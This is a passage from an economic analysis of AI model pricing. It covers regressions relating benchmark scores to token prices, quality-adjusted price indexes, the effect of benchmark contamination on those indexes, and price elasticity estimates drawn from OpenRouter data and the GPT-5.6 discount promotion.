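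The answer is wrong by a factor of ten. The right way to predict score from price is to fit a new line, with the score as the thing to predict. Call the score *x* and the log price *y*. The original slope *b* and the new slope *d* are

*b* = cov(*x*, *y*) / var(*x*)

*d* = cov(*x*, *y*) / var(*y*)

where var is the variance of a variable and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two variables move together. Multiplying the two slopes gives cov(*x*, *y*)² / (var(*x*) var(*y*)), which is R². So the new slope follows from two published numbers:

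*d* = R² / *b* = 0.101 / 0.039 ≈ 2.6 points per unit of log price

A doubled price therefore predicts a score 2.6 × 0.693, or about 1.8 points, higher.

Dividing by the original slope assumes that the whole price difference comes from capability. That would be true if R² were 1, in which case the two methods would agree. But in these data, 90% of the variation in price comes from other things. When one model costs twice as much as another, the most likely reasons are that it is closed, old, or from a company that charges more for everything. So the outsider should expect capability to explain only a small part of the gap.

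The mistake is easier to see with a bigger price difference. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. Dividing by the slope would put Fable 112 points ahead, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. The reverse regression predicts about 11 points. (Both figures apply a relationship from late 2025 to models released a year later, so neither is a serious estimate of the gap between these two.)

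Random error in benchmark scores also affects the two methods differently. In the original regression, it spreads the models out along the horizontal axis, which flattens the line. If noise made up a quarter of the variation in scores, the slope would be a quarter too low, and dividing by it would exaggerate the capability gap even more. In the reverse regression, the score is on the vertical axis, where random error adds scatter but leaves the slope right on average.

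The reverse regression predicts an average score, and individual models fall far from it. Knowing a model's price multiplies the typical error in guessing its score by √(1 − R²), or 0.95, so the error is only about 5% smaller than from guessing the average score every time. In October 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The regression predicts a lead of about 2.4 points for Fable, but Fable scored five points lower.

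Price doesn't seem to be more informative about capability when the models are similar. A rough calculation from the coefficients and standard errors in the table suggests that, between two models of the same developer, age and type, a doubled price predicts a lead of one to one and a half points. The controls remove many irrelevant reasons for a price difference, but they also remove much of the difference in capability.

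Some analysts avoid regression and divide capability by price. Du does a version of this for 318 models, which cost from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Only two are on the efficient frontier, both made by Liquid and priced at $0.01. The typical model costs 11.5 times as much as an efficient one would. On a scale where the frontier is 1, OpenAI's models average 0.12 and Anthropic's 0.04. But Du's quality scores run from 0 to 100, while the highest price is 15,000 times the lowest, so dividing one by the other mostly ranks models by how cheap they are.

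### Can such a regression check the benchmarks?

The regression takes the benchmark scores as given, so using it to check them is circular. If a developer had trained a model on the Index's questions and its score was ten points too high as a result, the model would sit too far to the right on the graph, below the line, and look like a bargain. A reader of the graph couldn't tell an inflated score from a low price.

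Zhu shows that the slope depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu rebuilt the capability scale without six of its ten linking benchmarks, which had shown signs of leaking into training data. The models' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the median price gradient fell by half. A gain of one standard deviation in capability goes with a price 2.7 times as high when all ten benchmarks are used, and 1.6 times as high without those six.

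Even the direction of change depends on the benchmarks. Using all ten, the gradient falls from 1.24 in early 2025 to 0.63 by July 2026, as if buyers were paying less and less extra for capability. Without the six it rises from 0.27 to 0.49. Prices are the same in both calculations and give no way to choose between them. (Zhu identified the six with a statistical test that can't prove leakage, so the scale without them isn't necessarily the better one.)

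Instead of using test scores, Du regresses the log of price on the log of training cost for 18 models and finds that a model that cost twice as much to train sells for about 35% more. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. More importantly, a developer pays for training before it sells any tokens, so training cost is not part of serving cost. If training cost is related to price, that is because models that cost more to train tend to be larger, better, or able to command a higher markup, and 18 models are far too few to separate these explanations.

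A more promising reply to the circularity objection uses the residual, the part of price that the regression leaves unexplained. If two models have the same score and one costs more, customers may have found that it works better on jobs the benchmarks don't cover. The residual is by construction uncorrelated with the score across the sample, so it could contain new information. But it would also contain everything else that affects price. whoisnnamdi lists uptime, content rules, support, privacy and data retention, integration with other software, and brand, and calls the mixture latent demand. That label is too narrow, because the residual also includes differences in serving cost, which have nothing to do with demand.

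Many hosts sell the same open-weight model, so differences in their prices can't come from the model's capability. Demirer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of prices across hosts was as high as 1.7 times the average price. Hosts that generate text faster charged more, but other measures of service were not significantly related to price. Some hosts may save money by running a compressed, slightly worse version of the model, but compression is unlikely to explain such a wide spread. So the same capability can sell at very different prices, even when buyers could easily switch hosts.

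The gap between open-weight and closed models is also too large for hidden capability to explain alone. Log price rises by 0.052 per Index point, so a gap of 2.00 in log price corresponds to 38 points. (This is the number of points needed to account for the whole gap, not the expected difference in score.) The Index would have to underrate closed models by 38 points relative to open-weight ones, more than half the score of the best model at the time. Closed models could still have an advantage of a few points that the Index misses, or a special strength for which buyers pay more than this rate, but most of the gap needs another explanation.

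None of the five regressions includes privacy or customer support, so their effect on price is unknown. Brand is included only through the developer's identity, which also reflects everything else the developer's models share, including any real advantage that the Index misses.

The evidence on how customers switch between models doesn't separate brand from capability. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Andrey Fradkin and coauthors, who found that a new model rarely draws users from another developer's models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, for example, most of the demand did not come from people using Google's Gemini. A developer whose customers stay can charge more at a given score. If they stay out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, the higher price isn't evidence of capability. But the switching evidence is equally consistent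 with customers staying because Claude is better at their work.

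## How the price of a fixed level of capability has changed

The regressions above compare models on sale at the same time. Over longer periods, new versions often launch at the old version's price, so list prices can hide the improvement. A quality-adjusted price tracks the cost of a fixed level of capability instead of the cost of a named model.

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls range from about 30% a year to a factor of 900 a year. The range is wide partly because the studies measure different things. Some track the lowest token price among models that reach a given score, and others track the cost of completing a whole test at that score. A few use a regression on all the models on sale, so that the index covers more than the cheapest models.

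### The cheapest model that reaches a score

a16z, a venture capital firm, publicized the simplest method in 2024. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open-weight Llama model managed the same score for $0.06. That is a thousandfold fall in three years, or tenfold a year.

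Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the method to six benchmarks in 2025, using prices from April 2023 to March 2025. For each benchmark, it took the score of a well-known model as a threshold, listed the models that set a new low price for reaching it, and fitted a trend line to those prices. Depending on the threshold, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

The table shows four thresholds, all set by the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which cost $37.50 per million tokens. The last column comes from the two endpoints of each trend line.

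| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Price | Total fall | Fall per year on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 208 times | 16 times |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 375 times | 36 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 313 times | 40 times |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 536 times | 77 times |

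GPT-4 is the same model in every row, so the rows differ only in when cheap models matched it. Llama 3.1 8B matched it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but scored 71% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86%. So the price of "GPT-4-level" capability depends on what the buyer wants the model to do.

Some thresholds are also very low. The often-quoted 40-fold annual fall in price is for scoring 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

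The figure of 900 comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same exam. Four models reached that score at successively lower prices between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12, a 63-fold fall in seven months. A trend line through the four prices, extended to a full year, gives a fall of about 900-fold, though no price actually fell that far. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

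Demirer and colleagues used bands of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as their thresholds. The price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or about 32 per year, and prices for the class of OpenAI's o1 fell at least as fast. But customers on OpenRouter did not pay less per token during 2025. They moved to better models instead, and the Index score of the model used for the median token rose from 30 in January to 44 by the end of the year.

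### The cost of a finished test

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, which varies widely between models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting did as well with about 5 million. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have risen nearly threefold, even though the same performance had become cheaper.

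Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which any provider sold them. They took the prices from web pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

log cost of the run = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(score) + *b*₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient *b*₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score.

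The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the rate was similar but much less certain, because the sample had only 19 models. These rates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. When Gundlach and colleagues included those models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

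Their rates are well below most of Epoch AI's. They started a year later, after the steepest early price falls, and had many more models per benchmark. They also counted tokens, which matters for reasoning models that are cheap per token but produce many tokens.

How fast prices fell also depended heavily on the level of capability. Models in the top band of GPQA scores became 31 times cheaper each year, while those in the bottom band became only 1.7 times cheaper. Prices in the bottom band probably fell less because several companies could already supply that level cheaply at the start of the period, which left little room for further cuts.

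Meanwhile, running the best model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, since each new leader was larger or reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved at only about half the overall pace. Du's list prices show a similar divide. Economy models halved in price every 1.10 years and mid-tier models every 1.55 years, but flagship prices followed almost no trend. (These are tiers of the market rather than fixed levels of capability, and each year's flagship is better than the last.)

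The best-known recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson 2026), a report for Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to its headline rate of 13 times a year. For each score, the report uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit available at the time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) puts this decline at six times the pace at which computing has become cheaper, so better hardware can account for only part of it.

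*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026. The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, or roughly a hundredfold a year. This well-known example is more extreme than the average.

### An index of the whole market

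Threshold and per-task studies track whichever model is the best value. A statistical agency needs an index of everything on sale, and usually uses a matched-model index, which tracks each existing model's price from month to month. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in the consumer price index. Such an index misses nearly all the improvement when sellers release better products without changing the prices of old ones. Economists encountered this problem earlier with microprocessors, when chip makers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

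A hedonic index instead uses a regression to adjust for capability. The OECD built one from the characteristics, prices and providers of AI models. According to Zhu, the index covers other media as well as text, and it fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a decline of 0.88 a year in logs.

Zhu's own index starts where the OECD's stops. It draws on 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, most of them recovered from archived web pages, and on the capability scale described earlier, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Only 500 models had both a price and a place on the scale. The scale comes from the equation

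logit(score) = sharpness × (capability − difficulty) + error

The fit gives each benchmark one sharpness and one difficulty, and each model one capability, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. GPQA Diamond sets the scale's zero and unit. Few benchmarks cover both old and new models, so Zhu uses ten that do as anchors. Zhu estimates the anchors' values first, then holds them fixed while fitting the other benchmarks and the models. A flaw in an anchor therefore affects the whole scale.

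The index itself comes from a second regression:

log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect + error

Here *β* is the price gradient. The month effect measures how expensive models were in that month compared with equally capable models in other months, and the series of month effects is the index. To let the gradient vary over time, Zhu runs the regression on a 13-month window, moves the window forward one month at a time, and adds only the newest month's change to the index.

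From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%, so it left out 86% of the log decline.

The regression also allows a split of the decline into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − *β* × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, or 0.97 a year. At the median gradient of 0.56, that gain would add about 0.54 a year to the log price (0.97 × 0.56). Zhu uses each window's own gradient and gets 0.58. The log price of a fixed level of capability therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

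All of the fall therefore comes from the capability term, which depends on benchmark scores. An outsider with only the price lists would have seen the average model's price rise 7% a year and could not have known that models were improving by a standard deviation a year. If the benchmarks overstated that improvement, the index would overstate the fall in price.

### A fall in three steps

Most of the decline came in a few months when new models went on sale. Zhu refitted the index without each new model to see how much of that month's change disappeared.

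| Month | Change in log index | New models with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1 (34% of the change), o3-mini (13%) |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

The models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002 in each of these months. Five of the six models in the table are small, cheap versions from a larger family. The February and September steps make up half of the decline, and starting the series one month later, after the February step, lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. A trend fitted to so few events is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

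The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Its seven monthly changes add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so the true change could be anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. This fits the higher launch prices of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. New models were still better than the ones before them, but customers paid higher prices for the improvement.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

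The table puts the main estimates in the same unit, the number of times cheaper a fixed level of capability becomes in a year.

| Measure | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model above a threshold, six benchmarks | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Cheapest GPT-4-class model on OpenRouter | about two years | 32 |
| Benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
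| Cheapest route to a score, five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| OECD hedonic index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
| Hedonic index, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

In Zhu's data, the lowest prices fell about as fast as the hedonic index. Among models more capable than the median of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of 1.6 a year (0.46 in logs), and among those above the 75th percentile it fell by a factor of 2.3 (0.84 in logs). So it explains little to say that the cheapest model falls in price faster than the average one.

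Timing probably matters more. The steep threshold estimates start from GPT-4's price of $37.50 in 2023. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4's MMLU score for $0.18. Another 40-fold fall within a year would have taken that price below half a cent.

The measured fall also depends on weighting. Zhu's index counts every listing equally, however few people use it. For 56 models with OpenRouter usage data in 2025, a hedonic index fell by 1.94 log points a year unweighted and 3.07 when weighted by tokens. Prices therefore fell by factors of about 7 and 21 a year, much closer to the results of the per-task studies. The sample is small and the intervals are wide (1.70 to 4.06 for the weighted index), but prices seem to have fallen fastest for the models customers used most.

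Zhu also tried to build a hedonic index of the price per completed task, but the results were inconclusive. Three versions covering different months gave annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval included zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model's count had never changed. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record low costs, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold rate.

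### Six suspect benchmarks

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training does better on it than its other scores predict. Zhu looked for this by comparing models released in different years, after allowing for scores bunching near the top of easy tests. On six of the nine anchors with enough data (MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and GPQA Diamond), models from different years performed differently relative to their other scores. Leaked questions are one possible cause, but so are differences in how developers trained the models. Zhu could run a more direct test, comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication, for only three of the ten anchors, because the others are older than nearly all the models.

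GPQA Diamond's place on the list is a problem for the other methods too. Epoch AI's figures of 40 and 900, the largest sample in Gundlach and colleagues, and the comparison of o3 with Luna all use it. If small, cheap models learned its questions in training, they crossed the threshold before they had the capability it was meant to indicate, and the price of that capability fell more slowly than the figures suggest. Zhu's scale can be rebuilt without the benchmark, but a threshold study that relies on it can't be corrected this way.

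As the previous section explained, removing the six anchors barely changes the order of the models (the rank correlation is 0.998) but halves the price gradient, which also changes the price index. The table gives the index's annual fall in logs under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
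| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu chose the random draws before seeing the results, and they give the slowest fall in the index. The draws add scatter unrelated to price, which flattens the gradient to about 0.61 of its value with the best estimates. No one knows whether the draws or the best estimates are the right treatment. With the best estimates, removing the six anchors lowers the gradient from 1.00 to 0.48, while the average capability gain hardly changes (1.48 standard deviations against 1.55). The index therefore falls more slowly without the anchors almost entirely because each unit of capability goes with a smaller difference in price.

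Two capability scales can rank models in the same order but give different gradients. Suppose three models cost $1, $2 and $8, and one scale puts them at 0, 1 and 3. Price then doubles with each unit of capability, and the gradient is 0.69. If a second scale puts them at 0, 2.9 and 3, the rank correlation between the scales is still perfect, but the gradient drops to 0.48 and the $8 model leads the $2 model by only 0.1.

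An outsider who wants to know the size of a capability gap, not just which model is ahead, therefore can't learn it from this kind of data. The next table shows how many standard deviations of capability go with a doubled price along each fitted line. Each figure is 0.69 divided by one of the gradients in the previous section. Those gradients are 1.24 and 0.63 with all ten anchors, and 0.27 and 0.49 without the six.

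| | First window, ending January 2025 | Last window, ending July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten anchors | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Without the six | 2.57 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the gap that corresponds to a twofold price difference doubled in a year and a half. In the second, it almost halved. Reading a gap off the line this way overstates the gap to expect between two real models, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the comparison between the cells matters more here than the size of any one gap.

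If the gradient really fell, rivals may have caught up with the leading models and squeezed their markups, or the best models may have become cheaper to run compared with the rest. But the fall might also come from the scale, if the old anchors stretched the distances between recent models. The random draws also give a fall, from 0.80 to 0.44, but they use the same ten anchors, so they can't show whether the fall is real.

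The rest of Zhu's audit gives more support to the scale's ordering of models. The scale agrees fairly well with votes by LMArena users, who compare models' answers side by side (the rank correlation has a magnitude of 0.70 across 69 models). These votes are a more independent check than another benchmark index because they don't come from a fixed set of test questions. The scale is also most precise for the strongest models, because more people test them; the typical standard error is 0.084 in the top fifth and 0.187 in the bottom fifth. So a lack of data on frontier models doesn't fully explain why the distances between models are poorly known.

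### Estimates since July 2026

Zhu's data end just before the round of price cuts that began on 30 July, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. An earlier version of the paper included August and reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year. That figure isn't evidence of the cuts, because the August prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and almost every listing changed with the source. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu dropped August from the main result.

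Even with a consistent source, the Luna cut would hardly have changed the index. An 80% cut lowers the log of one price by 1.61, which moves the average log price of 295 equally weighted listings by about 0.005. New models have had a larger effect. GPT-6 Luna, which arrived in September at an even lower price, is the same kind of small, cheap model that produced the steps of 2025, so a later index may well show another step.

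Methods that track the cheapest model would count the cut in full. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published on 19 August by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's measured cost per task. It estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier and that the decline was speeding up. If Luna was the cheapest model at some capability levels, its price cut alone accounts for a factor of five at those levels, and the fall over the rest of the year was only sixfold.

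The comparison of o3 with Luna probably includes the 30 July price cut. At Luna's launch price, $0.0004 buys about 67 output tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning about a PhD-level science question. At the price after the cut, it buys about 330. Part of the 725-fold fall would then come from OpenAI lowering the price three weeks after launch, although the model's capability had presumably not changed.

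## How usage responds when only the price changes

A model's usage depends on its price as well as on how good it is. To infer capability from token counts, an outsider therefore has to know how much a lower price alone would increase usage, which the price elasticity measures.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted usage against price for many models on OpenRouter and found an almost flat line. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. They concluded that demand was relatively insensitive to price.

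The same data show why that conclusion doesn't follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost users an average of $1.96 per million tokens and Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost $0.05. Claude had about 9,000 times the usage at 38 times the price. Nobody would infer that Qwen's developer could win customers by charging more. Claude is a much better model, and that is why it both costs more and sells more. Economists call this problem price endogeneity. Suppose usage follows

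log usage = constant − *e* × log price + *g* × capability + other influences

where *e* is the size of the price elasticity and *g* is how strongly capability attracts users. A line fitted to price and usage alone has the slope

−*e* + *g* × *d*

where *d* is how much capability rises, on average, with each unit of log price. Both *g* and *d* are positive, so the second term pulls the slope towards zero. If the true elasticity is 1.1, for instance, a value of 1.04 for *g* × *d* is enough to produce the nearly flat line. Capability here stands for anything else that buyers like and that goes with a high price, such as a trusted brand. Sellers may also raise prices because demand is high, which distorts the slope in the same direction.

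### Hosts selling the same model

Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. This doesn't work for closed models, whose sellers all charge nearly the same price. They used 32,539 daily token counts, each for one model on one host. They regressed the log of tokens on the log of the input price, controlling for the host's speed, the delay before its answer starts, and the length of text it accepts.

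They then added fixed effects, which give each day, model or host its own base level of usage. With date effects only, the regression compares every host of every open-weight model on the same day, so it still mixes good models with bad ones. Adding model effects removes lasting differences between models. The strictest version gives each model a separate base level for every day, and each host a base level for every model it sells. It tests whether a host gains usage relative to rivals selling the same model when its price falls relative to theirs.

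Suppose two hosts sell the same model at the same price. One cuts its price by 10% and its usage rises 20%, while the other keeps its price and its usage rises 8%. The 8% could come from anything that made the model more popular that day. Relative to the second host, the first host's usage rose by a factor of 1.20 / 1.08, or about 11%, and its price fell to 0.9 times the second host's, so the elasticity is exactly 1.

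Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) repeated the three regressions on about 53,000 observations from records that OpenRouter licensed to them. Their paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, is mainly about share prices. The table compares the two sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Base levels for | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each date | −0.55 (0.09) | −0.45 (0.10) |
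| Each date and each model | −1.08 (0.19) | −1.17 (0.21) |
| Each model on each date, and each host of each model | −1.11 (0.22) | +0.28 (0.35) |

In both studies, controlling for the model roughly doubles the estimate, as one would expect if better models both cost more and sell more. The studies' strictest estimates differ, and their intervals do not overlap. Demirer and colleagues' estimate has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.54 in size, while Borri and colleagues' has the wrong sign and is indistinguishable from zero.

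The reason for the gap isn't clear. Demirer and colleagues had token counts only for the ten largest hosts of each model, while the licensed records cover a longer period. Hosts also change prices in only about one week in twenty, so little price variation is left once each model has its own baseline for each day. The evidence therefore supports an elasticity of about 1.1 fairly well when the comparison accounts for model quality, but not when it also accounts for lasting differences between hosts. Demirer and colleagues called their estimates preliminary, and the abstract of their 2026 journal article does not mention them.

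Even an elasticity of 1.1 is strangely low for hosts selling the same product. Under the textbook markup rule, a seller facing an elasticity of 1.11 would charge 1.11 / 0.11, or about ten, times its cost, which is hard to believe of firms that constantly undercut one another. Customers probably don't check prices every day, so the daily response may be much smaller than the eventual one.

The estimate could also err in the other direction, because OpenRouter's software makes some of these choices. Customers can name a host or let a routing algorithm choose one based on price and other attributes. A host that cuts its price can therefore gain traffic without any customer noticing, so the estimate reflects both buyers' habits and OpenRouter's routing rule.

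Hosts of the same model also differ in accuracy. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent identical test questions to hosts of six open-weight models. Hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored from 40% to 75% on a short set of maths problems. One host of that model did nearly as well as the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was more than five points less accurate than the best.

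Leaving out accuracy probably doesn't bias the elasticity estimates much, because hosts' prices had almost no relation to their accuracy (the median correlation was +0.05). Higher-priced hosts were consistently faster, but Demirer and colleagues control for speed. That control is imperfect because a host slows down when it is busy, but they found very similar elasticities without it.

### Why the prices of named models say so little

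None of this measures how customers respond when a particular closed model gets cheaper, which is closer to what an outsider comparing Claude with GPT wants to know. In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to estimate this response from weekly data between August 2025 and February 2026. Only about 0.02% of the variation in price came from models changing their own prices. The rest came from price differences between models, which are distorted by differences in quality.

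Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheap ones. About 23% of the variation in the groups' average prices comes from changes over time, which is enough to study. To deal with endogeneity, Lisk used only the part of the price predicted by the number and quality of competing products. The resulting elasticity is about 0.78.

The figure is sensitive to the size of the market beyond OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. The elasticity is 0.78 if the whole market is twice the size of usage on OpenRouter, and 1.10 if it is one and a half times the size. A group's average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller has changed a price.

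A steadier result is that customers rarely switch between open-weight and closed models. When one product's price changed, usage of other products of the same type responded about 15 times as strongly as usage of the other type. A host of an open-weight model can therefore cut its price sharply without taking much business from a closed model like Claude.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The prices of some closed models fell sharply in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a promotion that ran from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI's two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, sold at half price through OpenRouter, while Sol, the largest, stayed at its list price. Three days into the promotion, OpenAI also cut its own list prices for Luna and Terra, and the discount applied on top of the new prices. Axios reported that OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper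 Chinese models.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens before 27 July | $1.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 27 to 29 July | $0.50 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| 30 July to 14 August | $0.10 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| From 15 August | $0.20 | $2.00 | $5.00, then $2.50 from 17 August |
| Daily tokens during the promotion, as a multiple of the 19 days before | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

For changes this large, the elasticity is the log of the usage ratio divided by the log of the price ratio. For most of the promotion Luna cost a tenth of its original price and Terra cost 40%:

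Luna: log 13.8 / log 10 ≈ 1.1

Terra: log 5.6 / log 2.5 ≈ 1.9

Sol's usage rose only 11%, from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion tokens a day, so general growth explains little of the change. Adjusting for that growth lowers Terra's elasticity from 1.9 to about 1.8 and leaves Luna's at 1.1. Counting the three days at half price separately also has little effect. If usage responded at once, it raises Luna's unadjusted elasticity to 1.2 and leaves Terra's at 1.9.

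Although this is far from a controlled experiment, it is the best available evidence on how usage of a closed model responds to price, because the model's price changed substantially on known dates while a sister model's price stayed the same.

The models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, as OpenRouter dates their launch to 9 July (Woolf's earlier date of 26 June may be that of the announcement). Customers were still trying them out, and some would have moved large jobs to them even without the discount. The baseline period starts on 8 July, a day before the launch, which lowers the baseline by about 5%. Luna and Terra together had only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the promotion, so a few customers could multiply that share.

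Sol is an imperfect comparison too. Some of its users presumably moved to Terra when Terra became much cheaper, in which case Sol's growth understates what would have happened without the discounts. Luna and Terra also competed with each other while both were on sale, so neither figure measures the response to a single price cut. And since the half-price offer apparently applied only to purchases through OpenRouter, customers who normally buy directly from OpenAI had a reason to switch. OpenRouter would count their tokens as new, even though those customers were using the model no more than before.

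Usage rose after the promotion ended, which is the hardest result to explain with any elasticity. On 15 August the prices of both models doubled, though they stayed below their July level because OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, daily tokens on the two models were 1.38 times as high as during the promotion. An elasticity calculated from only those two periods would be positive, when it should be negative.

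In a thread on X, OpenRouter attributed the rise mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used the discounted models, about 32% used them again afterwards, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Unless many new customers arrived in those six days, the ones who stayed must have used about four times as many tokens each as the average customer during the promotion. A few firms that moved big jobs in August could account for much of the measured response to price, and they may have moved them for reasons that had little to do with the discount.

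OpenRouter also has a stake in the result, since promotions bring it business and it earns a fee when customers buy credit. It chose the comparison periods and left out accounts that it classed as churned. If those accounts belong to customers who have since stopped using OpenRouter, leaving them out makes retention look better than it was. The jump was so large that the discounts very likely raised usage a great deal, but it is much less certain whether the elasticity was 1 or 2.

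### Do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

The title of OpenRouter's post refers to the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. For tokens, the usual question is whether customers spend more when prices fall. Spending is price times quantity, so a 1% price cut raises spending only if usage rises by more than 1%, which requires an elasticity above 1.

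By that test, the discounts raised spending on the discounted models. Luna's usage rose to 13.8 times its previous level at a tenth of the price, so customers spent about 1.4 times as much on it. Spending on Terra rose to about 2.2 times its previous level. Both spending figures assume that the mix of input, output and cached tokens stayed the same. The post gives no figure for total spending on OpenRouter, which could have fallen if customers used Luna in place of other models.

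OpenRouter's share figures suggest that rivals mostly kept their customers. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share of all tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total usage grew by roughly a tenth. On that estimate, other developers' tokens rose by a few per cent, although Anthropic's fell. Luna and Terra's share rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of that gain came from other developers, but a developer can lose share without losing usage when the total is growing.

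Demirer and colleagues use their elasticity of 1.11 to argue against a Jevons effect in the short run. When one host cuts its price, most of its new customers come from other hosts or other models. If every seller cut prices together, those customers would have no reason to switch, so demand would grow only through new usage. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be well below that of a single host, and probably below 1.

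The reasoning is sound, but the GPT-5.6 discounts cast doubt on its starting estimate, a host elasticity of 1.1. A model should be harder to replace than one of its hosts, so its elasticity should be lower, but Terra's 1.9 is higher. Customers may notice a well-advertised 60% discount and ignore hosts' small daily price changes, or flaws in the experiment may inflate Terra's figure. If hosts' true elasticity is much larger than 1.1, it no longer implies a market elasticity below 1.

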